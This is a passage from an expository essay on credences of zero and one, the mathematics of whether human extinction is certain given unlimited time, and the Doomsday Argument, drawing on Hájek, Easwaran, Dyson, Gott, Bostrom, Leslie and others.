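Hájek compares the debate to an arms race in which his side finds a set of possibilities too large for the existing numbers, the defenders of regularity introduce more numbers, and his side finds a larger set. Mancosu and Massas (2023) prove in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* that if every set of outcomes has a probability, regularity fails whenever there are at least as many outcomes as possible probability values. Mathematicians can find a large enough hyperreal system for any particular set of outcomes, but no single system is large enough for all of them.

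Easwaran doubts that anyone could have a hyperreal credence in an ordinary claim. Credences presumably depend on physical facts, and real numbers seem to be enough to describe those. Proving that there is a rule for turning such a description into hyperreal credences requires more than the basic axioms of set theory. Mathematicians typically add the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without providing a way to construct them. It would be odd if the connection between people's brains and their beliefs depended on such an axiom.

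### Living without regularity

In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek (2012) concludes that rationality does not require regularity. He rebuts the defences of regularity and argues that it conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, he proves that any assignment of probabilities will give some genuine possibilities zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value, or no value.

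Easwaran argues that defenders of regularity commit a "numerical fallacy" by expecting a single number to record everything about a person's attitude to a claim. A full description of her state of mind also includes the possibilities she has not ruled out and her conditional credences. She has ruled out a contradiction but not the dart hitting an exact point, so she can consider the dart hitting that point more likely although both have probability zero. He suggests two ways to compare claims with equal probabilities. One claim is more likely than another if it is true in all the same possibilities and some extra ones, or if it has the higher credence given that at least one of the two claims is true.

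Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, found a case that neither comparison gets right. If a number between 0 and 1 is picked at random, the range from 0.1 to 0.2 is as likely to contain it as the range from 0.8 to 0.9. If every possible value adds to a range's likelihood, removing the exact value 0.2 from the first range makes it slightly less likely than the second. But both ranges still have a probability of 0.1, neither contains the other, and each has a credence of one half given that the number is in one of them. Thong allows that somebody may find a better rule, or that Easwaran could settle for a rule that leaves some pairs of events unranked.

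Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, generalises the problem. He shows that these four claims cannot all be true:

- Rational credences are real numbers.
- How a rational person ranks events by likelihood depends entirely on which events include which others and on comparisons between her credences, conditional or not.
- A suitable difference between two of her conditional credences is enough to make her more confident in one event than in another.
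- For a lottery whose tickets are all the natural numbers, there are two particular ways of ranking the events that differ from each other, and a rational person could have either.

Philosophers have defended each of the first three, though not always together, and Thong considers the last at least plausible. His proof doesn't show which to drop. Someone who drops the first could go back to infinitesimals, with the problems already described. Dropping the second means accepting that a person's confidence has some structure that neither her credences nor the relations between events capture.

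Pruss proposes a more practical solution in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021). He observes that endless coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice, but other cases of zero probability do. He argues that scientists can handle these with ordinary real-valued probabilities by choosing an assignment that preserves "enough" regularity. For example, a physicist might wonder whether a force weakens with exactly the square of distance. If she spreads her credence evenly over exponents between 1.9 and 2.1, an exponent of exactly 2 gets probability zero. She can instead reserve 20% for exactly 2 and spread the other 80% over the range. The hypotheses anyone is likely to care about can all have positive probability, because there are few enough of them to list.

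### Certainty about evidence

If the logical version of regularity applied to a person's credences at all times, ordinary Bayesian updating on her first observation would also violate it. Her credence in the evidence $E$ would become $P(E \mid E)$, which is one. For example, a woman who sees rain and updates on it becomes certain that it is raining, although rain is not logically necessary.

Jeffrey's method, which the last section applied to a birdwatcher's uncertain glimpse, avoids this. In symbols, if an experience changes a person's credence in $E$ to $q$, her new credence in any claim $A$ is

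$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = q\,P(A \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

If $P(A)$ was above zero, at least one of the two conditional credences is too. So as long as $q$ is strictly between zero and one, the new credence in $A$ is above zero, and a person who starts out regular remains regular. The method doesn't help someone who started with a credence of zero in $E$ because, as Easwaran notes, it still relies on credences conditional on $E$, which the usual definition then leaves undefined.

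Easwaran's version of regularity offers an alternative to Jeffrey's method. It permits a credence of one in the evidence if learning something means no longer regarding the alternatives as possible. With either approach, a defender of regularity can allow a person to be as certain of a conclusion as she is of the evidence that logically implies it.

### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

Yudkowsky goes further than regularity and argues that zero and one are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer. He would not give a probability of one even to truths of logic and arithmetic. His main reason is that zero and one lie at minus and plus infinity on the log-odds scale.

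The obvious reply is that the addition rule gives some claims a probability of one. If $A$ has a probability of 0.3 and "not $A$" has 0.7, then "$A$ or not $A$" has a probability of one. Anyone who rejects probabilities of one must either give up that rule or hold that "$A$ or not $A$" has no probability. "$A$ and not $A$" raises the same problem for zero. Yudkowsky concedes that mathematicians would have to find new proofs for results that assume the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to one.

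He gives the example of a die, which might not show a number from one to six because it could land on its edge or a meteor could strike it. This is a good reason to add "something else happens" to the list of outcomes, but the probabilities of all the outcomes then add up to one again.

The infinities are also partly a product of the scale. On the scale of ordinary odds, a probability of zero corresponds to odds of zero, which is finite, and only a probability of one corresponds to infinite odds. Yet being certain that a claim is false is the same as being certain that its denial is true. The same certainty can therefore have finite or infinite odds depending on whether it is expressed about the claim or its denial, so the choice of scale can't determine whether that certainty is rational.

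Yudkowsky is right that people make mistakes in logic and arithmetic. Probability theory usually describes an ideal reasoner who makes none. A real person who has finished a long calculation should be less than certain of the answer, even if it is a theorem. That is a reason to be modest about one's own reasoning, but it doesn't require removing zero and one from the theory.

### Four claims about doom

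"Humanity ends or it does not" is a truth of logic. Every version of regularity permits assigning it a credence of one, and the addition rule requires doing so.

"Humanity died out last year" is logically possible, and a person should give it some positive credence before looking at any evidence. But it is inconsistent with her being a living human today. If she is certain that she is a living human, her credence should be zero, which Shimony's conditional version of regularity allows. The asteroid of 400 BC is different, because historical evidence makes it improbable but can't logically rule it out. If she slightly doubts that she is a living human, Jeffrey's method leaves her with a correspondingly slight credence that humanity has died out.

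Humanity lasting for ever is like a coin landing heads on every toss in an endless series. On some models of the risk, it has a probability of exactly zero for the same reason, even though those models don't make it impossible. Someone who was certain of such a model could give eternal survival a credence of zero without being dogmatic. But if she gave any positive credence to a model on which humanity has a positive chance of lasting for ever, her overall credence would have to be positive too.

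"Humanity is extinct by 2100" has none of these features. Neither logic nor any observation so far settles it. The examples from infinity don't support giving it zero or one, because they depend on there being infinitely many rival possibilities, and here there are only two. The exact instant of extinction might have a probability of zero, like an exact point on the dartboard, but "by 2100" covers a stretch of time, like a region of the board. Hájek and Easwaran may well be right that regularity is not a universal law of rationality. If so, a credence of zero is sometimes reasonable for something that could happen, but a person who was certain either way about extinction by 2100 would still have to explain why it is one of those cases.

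## Whether extinction is certain given unlimited time

Any constant risk of extinction, however small, makes eventual extinction certain. To see why, take the hazard rate, which is the probability of extinction in a given period, given survival up to it. If the hazard in century $i$ is $h_i$, the probability of surviving the first $n$ centuries is

$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

This doesn't assume that the risks in different centuries are independent, because each hazard is already conditional on survival so far.

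With the constant hazard of 0.1% per century from the earlier example, the chance of survival halves about every 693 centuries and tends to zero. A smaller hazard lengthens the half-life but doesn't change the limit. At one in a billion per century, the half-life is 69 billion years. The chance of survival also tends to zero if the hazard varies, as long as it never drops below some fixed level above zero.

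*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only a constant hazard is memoryless. Under a constant hazard, a species that has survived for a million years has exactly the same prospects as it had at the start. This is a strange assumption about humanity, whose risks change with its technology and population size.

### Risks that fall fast enough

If every hazard is below one, the chance of lasting forever is above zero if and only if the sum of the hazards is finite.

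1. For any hazard $h$, $1-h \le e^{-h}$, so $S_n \le e^{-(h_1+\cdots+h_n)}$. If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, the probability of survival shrinks to zero.
2. If the sum is finite, then from some century onwards the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. The probability of dying out after that point cannot exceed their sum, so anyone who gets there has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. The chance of getting there is a product of finitely many numbers above zero, so it is above zero too.

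| Hazards in successive centuries | Sum | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every century | infinite | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … | infinite | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25, … | about 0.64 | 50% |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, 1/48, … | 1/3 | about 70% |

The second row shows that a hazard can fall towards zero and still make extinction certain. The probability of surviving $n$ centuries is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \cdots \times \tfrac{n}{n+1}$, which cancels to $1/(n+1)$ and approaches zero as $n$ grows. In the last row, the hazard starts at one in six and halves every century. More than half of the 30% chance of extinction falls in the first century.

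Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same condition in continuous time. They write the probability of lasting for ever as $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is the total area under the curve of the hazard over time. (Their catastrophes include permanent losses of welfare as bad as extinction.) If technology stopped advancing while the hazard was above zero, $X$ would be infinite and catastrophe certain. Repeatedly resetting the world to 1924 would not help much either, since people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs each time and would presumably fail eventually. Their main reason for hope is that people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more to protect. In their model, this can make the hazard rise at first and then fall fast enough for $X$ to be finite.

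However, the model leaves out natural risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 per year. If it stayed at that upper bound, humanity would have a 50% chance of going extinct from natural causes within about 600,000 years, and would eventually go extinct with certainty, however safe technology became. Humanity can last forever only if every kind of risk falls fast enough.

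Spreading to other worlds could reduce many risks at once. Suppose people live on one world in the first century, two in the second, three in the third and so on. Each world has a 10% chance of dying out in any century, independently of the others, and survivors resettle the dead ones. The chance that all the worlds die out in the same century is 10% in the first century, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third and so on. These chances add up to 1/9, and humanity has an 89% chance of lasting for ever. But if there is also a fixed chance per century, however small, of something that kills everyone on every world, the chance of lasting for ever is zero again.

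### Populations that must die out

Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied a similar problem in the 1870s, when they asked whether surnames must disappear. In their model, now called a branching process, each person independently has a random number of children who carry on the name, with the same probabilities for everyone. Galton and Watson concluded that every surname eventually dies out, which is wrong. The correct theorem has two cases:

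- If people have at most one such child on average, the line dies out with probability one, unless everyone always has exactly one.
- If they have more than one on average, the line has a positive chance of lasting for ever, and if it does, it grows without limit.

For example, suppose each person has two children with probability 3/4 and none with probability 1/4, an average of 1.5. Let $q$ be the probability that one person's line dies out. It dies out if the person has no children, or has two and both of their lines die out, so

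$$q = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 q^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 1/3. The probability that the line has ended after one generation is 1/4. Putting that into the right-hand side of the equation gives the probability for two generations, about 0.30, and repeating the step gives about 0.32 for three. These probabilities rise towards 1/3 without passing it, so 1/3 is the correct solution, and one person's line has a two in three chance of lasting for ever. For ten people, the probability that all their lines die out is $(1/3)^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049.

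For eight billion people, the probability would be extremely small, but the model's assumptions fail for humanity. A pandemic or an asteroid could kill people in many families at once, so families do not die out independently. And no population can keep growing indefinitely in a habitat of fixed size.

Jagers and Zuyev (2020), in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, drop both assumptions. They let births and deaths depend on one another and on everything that has happened before. They follow the population through each change in its size, and assume only two things about these changes:

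1. There is some size $K$, the carrying capacity, at or above which the population does not grow on average. It may exceed $K$, which is why they call the limit "soft".
2. Whatever has happened so far, the next change is a single death with probability at least $\varepsilon$, a fixed number above zero.

Under these assumptions, extinction has probability one. The first assumption ensures that the population always drops back below $K$. It then has at most $K-1$ members, so the probability that they all die before another birth is at least $\varepsilon^{K-1}$. If the population recovers, it eventually drops below $K$ again and faces the same minimum risk. The probability that it escapes $k$ times is at most $(1-\varepsilon^{K-1})^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows, as the probability of survival does over time under a constant hazard.

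The theorem sets no useful limit on how long extinction might take. With $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the minimum risk at each drop is about 1 in 3,800. With $K$ at ten billion, it is a decimal with almost four billion zeros before the first nonzero digit. *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner, 2014) studies populations that tend to grow below the carrying capacity and shrink above it. The time such a population typically lasts grows exponentially with $K$, and the paper calls it "exorbitantly long" for a habitat that can hold millions. If humanity dies out much sooner, the cause will be something that kills a great many people together.

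Both of the theorem's assumptions could fail. Jagers and Zuyev point out that if the chance of the last member dying falls quickly enough over time, the population may last for ever, which is the finite-sum condition again. The theorem also doesn't cover people who stop having children and never die, because their numbers never change. It doesn't apply either if the carrying capacity keeps growing, as it might if it is physically possible for people to spread through space without end.

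### Whether the universe allows life for ever

Physicists have expected the universe to run down since Hermann von Helmholtz proposed its "heat death" in 1854, as Ćirković recounts in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. Living things give off waste heat as they use up concentrated energy, and a galaxy has only a finite supply of that energy. But the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that life might continue indefinitely.

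Dyson accepted that life must end if consciousness requires flesh and blood, which have to stay warm. But he assumed that consciousness depends only on structure, so life could move into other materials and run at lower temperatures. He also assumed that a creature at half the temperature would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power. Each thought would then take half as much energy, so a society that kept cooling forever could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy.

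The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. The most heat that a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces, so below some temperature it can no longer keep up. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which life would think in bursts and go on radiating while it slept. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time awake both fall in proportion to $t^{-3/8}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. The total time experienced and the total energy used are then proportional to

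$$\int t^{-3/4}\,dt \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int t^{-9/8}\,dt$$

The first integral grows without limit and the second doesn't. A society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

Dyson assumed a universe that expands for ever without accelerating and whose protons never decay. But in the late 1990s, astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman considered the consequences if the cause is a cosmological constant, a fixed density of energy in empty space. Space would then never cool below a fixed temperature. Staying colder than that would take energy for refrigeration, so each thought would require a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply would allow only finitely many thoughts.

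Krauss and Starkman argued that life cannot be eternal in any expanding universe. A civilisation can collect only finite energy, and the alarm clocks that wake it from hibernation must eventually break. A finite system also has finitely many energy states, and it drops to a lower one each time it gives off heat, so it eventually runs out of states. They allowed one speculative escape, that people might learn to create new universes or move information into them. They also noted that the available energy could support life like ours for more than $10^{50}$ years.

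According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his argument still works for analog computers, but accepted that life cannot go on forever if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, think life's fate depends on what causes the acceleration. They agree that a true cosmological constant dooms all life. But if the cause is something that thins out as space expands, they think the minimum temperature can fall quickly enough for Dyson's plan to work. They also dispute the argument about energy states, because new, lower states keep becoming available in such a universe, though they call this reply speculative.

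So the physical case for an end to all life is strong if the cosmological constant really is constant, and disputed if it isn't. The case for human extinction is stronger, because even Dyson's optimistic scenario requires our descendants to give up their bodies. If they would no longer count as human, Dyson's argument gives humanity no way to last forever.

### When the hazard is unknown

Nobody knows the hazard rate, and uncertainty about it changes the long-run figures a great deal. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied this problem to explain why people discount delayed rewards as they do. Suppose the hazard is some constant $\lambda$, and a person's prior for it is exponential with mean $1/T$, so that low hazards are more probable than high ones. For a known $\lambda$, the probability of surviving to time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this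 over the prior gives

$$P(\text{survive to } t) = \int_0^\infty T e^{-T\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule of the same form for predicting how long something will last, with the thing's present age in place of $T$. In the next table, $T$ is 1,000 centuries, so the mean hazard is 0.1% per century.

| Centuries | Survival if the hazard is known to be 0.1% | Survival if 0.1% is only the mean |
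|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | less than $10^{-434}$ | 0.1% |

The uncertainty hardly matters over one century, but over a million centuries nearly all the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the hazard was far below 0.1% all along. A person who sees humanity survive should therefore lower her estimate of the hazard, which after time $t$ will be $1/(T+t)$. The probability of lasting forever is still zero, because this estimate falls too slowly. Like the hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it has an infinite sum over time.

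The same is true of any prior that spreads credence smoothly over constant hazards above zero. As $t$ grows, $e^{-\lambda t}$ tends to zero for every positive $\lambda$, so the probability that humanity lasts for ever equals the credence that $\lambda$ is exactly zero. To give humanity any chance of lasting for ever, a person must give some credence to a hazard of exactly zero or to hazards that fall fast enough. If she gives 10% to the hazard that starts at one in six and halves every century, and 90% to constant hazards above zero, her probability that humanity lasts for ever is 10% of 70%, or 7%.

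Extinction is certain within several of these models, but all of them could be false. A person may well be nearly sure that humanity will end eventually, given what physicists think about dark energy. To be completely sure, she would have to give zero credence to a changing cosmological constant, an escape into another universe, or anything else that might let people last forever.

Even if humanity is certain to end *eventually*, the probability of extinction this century could be anything from zero upwards, because changing the hazard in one century, or in a million, cannot make an infinite sum of hazards finite. *Most likely is not likely* gives the example of rolling a 120-sided die until it shows a one. The game will almost surely end, and it is more likely to end on the first roll than on any other, but the chance of that is below 1%. Similarly, with a constant hazard of 0.1% per century,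 this century is more likely than any other to be humanity's last, but the chance that it will be is one in a thousand.

A chance that humanity will last forever limits the risk of extinction this century. Anyone who gives humanity a 70% chance of never dying out can give extinction by 2100 a probability of at most 30%.

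## The Doomsday Argument and how far it can move a probability

People usually estimate the risk of extinction from what they know about threats such as asteroids, pandemics and wars. The Doomsday Argument takes our low birth rank as a reason to raise that estimate, whatever it is. The cosmologist Brandon Carter had the idea first but did not publish on it. *The Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 2002) says that the philosopher John Leslie was the first to state the argument clearly in print, in 1989, and that several physicists seem to have thought of it independently.

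### Two possible totals

Bostrom compares the argument to drawing a ball from an urn. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another that looks the same holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A man tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the other. The likelihood ratio is 100,000, so he should be 99.999% confident that he chose the ten-ball urn.

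The Doomsday Argument treats your birth rank like the number on the ball. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, sets it out with these numbers:

1. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose for simplicity that the number who will ever live is either 200 billion (the short future) or 200 trillion (the long future).
2. Give each future a prior, based on the known risks and leaving your birth rank aside.
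3. Reason as if you were drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live. This is an application of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which tells you to treat yourself as a random draw from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist, past, present and future. If $N$ humans ever live, your probability of having any particular rank from 1 to $N$ is $1/N$.
4. Your actual rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable in the short future than in the long one.
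5. Multiply the prior odds by this likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{short} \mid \text{rank})}{P(\text{long} \mid \text{rank})} = \frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})} \times \frac{N_{\text{long}}}{N_{\text{short}}}$$

Nobody knows their exact rank, but this makes no difference, because the probability of having a rank between, say, 50 and 70 billion is also 1,000 times higher in the short future than in the long one.

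A ratio of 1,000 adds 30 decibels to the log odds. The next table also gives results for a long future of $2 \times 10^{20}$ people, where the ratio is a billion.

| Prior for the short future | If the long future has 200 trillion people | If it has $2 \times 10^{20}$ people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% | about 99.9% |
| 1% | about 91% | about one in ten million below 1 |
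| 50% | about 99.9% | about one in a billion below 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the prior for the short future is $p$ and the ratio of the two totals is $R$, the remaining credence in the long future is

$$P(\text{long} \mid \text{rank}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + pR}$$

A large enough $R$ makes this as small as you like, but it stays above zero whenever $R$ is finite and $p$ is below one. So the argument cannot produce certainty from finite numbers and a prior strictly between zero and one. Our rank completely rules out only totals below 60 billion, and we already knew that at least that many people had lived.

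The Doomsday Argument works even if we are not unusually early. A 1999 review of one of Leslie's books in the London Review of Books explains why. Suppose an urn contains either 20 names or 40, and yours is the 20th to come out. This favours 20 names by two to one, even though 20th is right in the middle of 40, because each position is less probable when there are more of them.

A future that is short in number of births also need not end soon. Bostrom considers a population that levels off at 12 billion, with people living for about 80 years. About 150 million people would then be born each year, and the 140 billion births left in Olum's short future would take about 930 years. If the population instead fell to 100 million, the same number of births would take about 112,000 years.

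### How much depends on the prior

The near-certainty in the last column of the table depends on leaving out every total between 200 billion and $2 \times 10^{20}$. Suppose a woman initially gives 1% to 200 billion, 49% to 200 trillion and 50% to $2 \times 10^{20}$. After she applies the argument, her credence is about 95% in the smallest total and about 5% in the middle one. She is not almost certain of the smallest total, even though she has almost ruled out the largest.

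Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, applied the argument to a family of priors in which the probability that $N$ people will ever live is proportional to $1/N^s$ up to some maximum. A prior with $s = 0$ makes all totals equally probable, and a higher $s$ favours smaller ones. The argument multiplies the prior by the likelihood $1/N$, which turns $1/N^s$ into $1/N^{s+1}$ and so adds one to $s$. For example, if the maximum is a billion times our rank, the probability that the total exceeds 1,000 times our rank, or 60 trillion people, changes as follows.

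| $s$ | Knowing only that the total is at least our rank | After the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Kopf and his co-authors compared the expected totals. If $s$ is above 2, a person already expects humanity to end before many more people have lived, and the argument lowers the expected total only somewhat. If $s$ is below 1, the expected total remains very large after the argument. With $s = 0$ and the same maximum, it is about 48 million times our rank. The argument changes the expectation from a long future to a short one only when $s$ is between about 1 and 2. With $s = 1.5$, for example, it cuts the expected total from about 32,000 times our rank to three times our rank.

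They don't claim that the true prior has this form, but they mention one way it could arise. If the population grows exponentially until a disaster that is equally likely at any time destroys it, $s$ is 1 plus the ratio of the hazard rate to the growth rate. If the population grows by 1% a year and the hazard is 0.1% a year, $s$ is 1.1, and the argument matters a great deal. But a population can't grow like that forever, so this model is a poor guide to the distant future.

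### Gott's version

Gott (1993) published his own version in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. He used "the Copernican principle" to mean that we are unlikely to occupy a special place, because few places are special. He applied this to time. If you come across something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of that lifetime. In that middle part, the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times the time already past.

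Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His rule gives it a 95% chance of lasting between about two and a half months and 312 years more. The wall fell in 1989, 20 years after he saw it. If our species is 200,000 years old, the rule gives it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

This calculation does not mention a prior, but it has a Bayesian equivalent, which Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, sets out using birth ranks. Take a prior for the total $N$ proportional to $1/N$, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range, such as 100 billion to 1 trillion and 1 trillion to 10 trillion. Multiplying by the likelihood $1/N$ gives a posterior for someone of rank $r$ of $r/N^2$, for totals of at least $r$. The probability that the total exceeds $Z$ times our rank is then

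$$P(N > Zr \mid r) = \int_{Zr}^{\infty} \frac{r}{N^2}\,dN = \frac{1}{Z}$$

If you are the 60 billionth person born, the argument gives a 50% chance that more than 120 billion people will ever live and a 5% chance that more than 1.2 trillion will. Gott put the probability that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because he expected colonisation to produce at least a billion times as many people as have lived so far.

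Gott's version is less alarming than the two-total version because it spreads credence over every possible total. It gives a 70% probability to a total of 200 billion or fewer, and this figure doesn't rise if we consider even larger totals. The probability of large totals falls so slowly that the expected total is infinite, as Kopf and his co-authors note.

For the near future, though, the prediction depends heavily on whether we count years or births. If our species is 200,000 years old, the probability of extinction within a century is about 0.05% when we count years, but 20% when we count births and assume that 15 billion people are born in that century. Bostrom argues that we should count births, since more people find themselves alive when the population is large.

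He also argues that Gott's version fails because it leaves out what else we know. A terrorist with a truck full of explosives and a plan to destroy Stonehenge tonight should not use the monument's age to estimate how long it will last. We also know a lot about the risks to humanity, so we have no reason to use a prior that leaves them out. A person who thinks that extinction this century is very improbable could reasonably end up with a probability far below 20%, even if she accepts the self-sampling assumption.

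Gott's prior lets the Doomsday Argument raise a credence from arbitrarily close to zero, but not from zero itself. The prior sets no maximum on the total, so its probabilities cannot add up to one. Suppose we impose a maximum $L$ and then raise it without limit. Before the argument, the probability that the total is at most 20 times our birth rank $r$ is $\ln 20 / \ln(L/r)$, which shrinks towards zero but is positive for every finite $L$. After the argument, it approaches 95%. The credence seems to rise from zero in the limit, but there the probability of having our particular birth rank is also zero, so Bayes' theorem gives no answer.

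### Whether we are a random sample

The reviewer in the *London Review of Books* argues that the comparison with an urn fails because nobody drew us at random from all the humans who will ever live. A person who considers the argument today was bound to be alive today, whether humanity ends soon or not, so her birth rank is not evidence for either outcome.

Leslie defends the Doomsday Argument by appealing to bets. Suppose everyone who ever lives bets that the total number of humans will be less than 20 times their own birth rank. Whatever the total is, about 95% of them will win. The reviewer replies that a proportion in a population may not be the right probability for any individual. For example, Florida could have a higher death rate than Georgia because a larger share of its residents are old, even if people of every age were less likely to die there.

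In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) defend the likelihood of $1/N$ without claiming that any draw took place. A game show contestant looking for a prize behind one of three doors can give each door a probability of one third because she doesn't know where the prize is, without believing that anyone chose the door at random. Brewer and colleagues accept that people born very early would draw badly mistaken conclusions, but point out that unusual data can mislead any statistical method.

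We already know our birth rank, so Bostrom asks what we would believe if we did not. This approach works well for the urn, because the man can consider his probabilities before he looks at the ball. If he accepts that number 7 was much more likely to come from the small urn, he must change his mind when he sees it. But it is hard to describe someone who knows everything we know about the risks to humanity without knowing her own birth rank. Bostrom concludes that a sceptic can still reject the likelihood of $1/N$ unless somebody describes such a case or finds another argument for that likelihood.

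The review raises another difficulty. Suppose an urn contains either all the balls from 1 to 100 or a random ten of them. If it contains only ten, ball 3 has a one in ten chance of being among them and, if it is there, a one in ten chance of being drawn. Its overall chance of being drawn is one in 100, the same as for the full urn, so drawing it is no evidence of how many balls the urn contains. The Doomsday Argument works only if we were certain to exist even if few people ever live. The self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence for a larger population, rejects that certainty and so cancels the shift.

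### Which reference class

Anyone who uses the self-sampling assumption must also decide who belongs to the reference class. In an example of Olum's, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten humans. If it lands tails, he creates the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You find that you are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you had only a one in 100 chance of being human if the coin landed tails, so you should be 99% confident of heads. If they don't, your credence in heads should stay at 50%. Olum finds it absurd that the answer should depend on the mental abilities of chimpanzees when you already know you aren't one.

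Leslie thought people could choose the class to suit their question. Someone who cared only about the future of two-armed humans, for instance, could leave out three-armed descendants. But a newborn who knew the argument could then choose the class of everyone born in the same week as her or later. If 150 million people are born each year, this class would be about 5,200 times as large if humanity lasted a century as it would be if humanity ended that week. She would have to multiply her odds that humanity would end that week, rather than last a century, by about 5,200.

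Leslie replied, crediting Carter, that the prior probability of humanity ending in that week is tiny, so the conclusion need not be frightening. Bostrom objects that the same prior still leads to different answers for different reference classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give extinction by 2100 a prior of 25%. If the total number of humans would be ten times larger without that extinction, your credence rises to 77%. But if you count only people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, the total might be 100 times larger without it, and your credence rises to 97%. You can't hold both credences at once, and changing the prior to get a more sensible answer would defeat the purpose of having one.

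Brewer and his co-authors, who use a method called Full Indexical Conditioning, reply that the choice of reference class doesn't matter as long as the class is large enough for the question. Your share of the whole genus *Homo* is your share of *Homo sapiens*, $1/N$, multiplied by our species' share of the genus. If your prior for our species' share doesn't depend on $N$, widening the class doesn't change your conclusions about $N$.

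Often it does depend on $N$, however. Suppose the class also includes $10^{16}$ animals, and that this number would be the same however long humanity lasted. The whole class would then be only 2% larger in Olum's long future than in his short one, and a 1% prior for the short future would rise to about 1.02%, instead of 91%. So the choice of reference class can matter a great deal, and Bostrom thinks it is partly subjective. But the choice can't change the argument's limits as long as the class is finite in both futures, because the likelihood ratio is then finite too.

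### A future that is still open

If the number of people who will ever live is not yet settled, it is unclear how anyone could be a random draw from all of them. Suppose an experimenter puts people in rooms 1 to 10 and then tosses a coin to decide whether to fill another 990. To give you an equal chance of being in any room that will ever be occupied, she must know how the coin will land before she decides whether to put you in one of the first ten. She can do this if she can predict the toss, but not if its outcome is truly random. Olum, who gives a similar example, suspects that this is why Leslie thinks the Doomsday Argument depends on determinism.

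Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, concedes that the argument is weaker in a world that isn't deterministic, because there may be no fact yet about how many humans will ever live. He thinks it can still give us reason not to believe that a long future "is as good as determined". In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008), he accepts that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world.

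Bostrom disagrees with Leslie that indeterminism would seriously weaken the argument. Olum thinks it would be strange if our prospects depended on whether the world is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes of a quantum coin toss happen, so both groups of people exist. Even defenders of the argument agree that it doesn't apply in that case. The probability of a disaster should not depend on how physicists interpret quantum mechanics. But if Leslie is right, the full factor of 1,000 applies only if it is already settled which of Olum's two futures will happen.

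### When the chance is known

Suppose a gambler is about to make a bet with a 50% chance of winning. If she wins, she will fund space colonies, and 1,000 times as many people will eventually live. The Doomsday Argument seems to imply that she should be 99.9% sure of losing. Olum uses a case like this to suggest that the argument is flawed.

In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) imagines a person who knows that humanity has a 50% chance of ending after 100 billion people and a 50% chance of ending after 100 quadrillion. She then learns that she is the 70 billionth. The Doomsday Argument multiplies her odds on an early end by a million, but Thomas argues that her credence in an early end should be 50% after she learns her birth rank. He defends a version of the Principal Principle, Lewis's rule that credences should match known chances. His version applies once a person knows who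 she is and when she lives.

So before learning it, he should have been almost certain of the longer future, with odds of a million to one. Thomas admits that such confidence would be "ridiculous", but the situation would be too, because someone in it would have to know the chance of extinction while having almost no idea who he was or when he lived. We have little reason to trust our intuitions about such a case.

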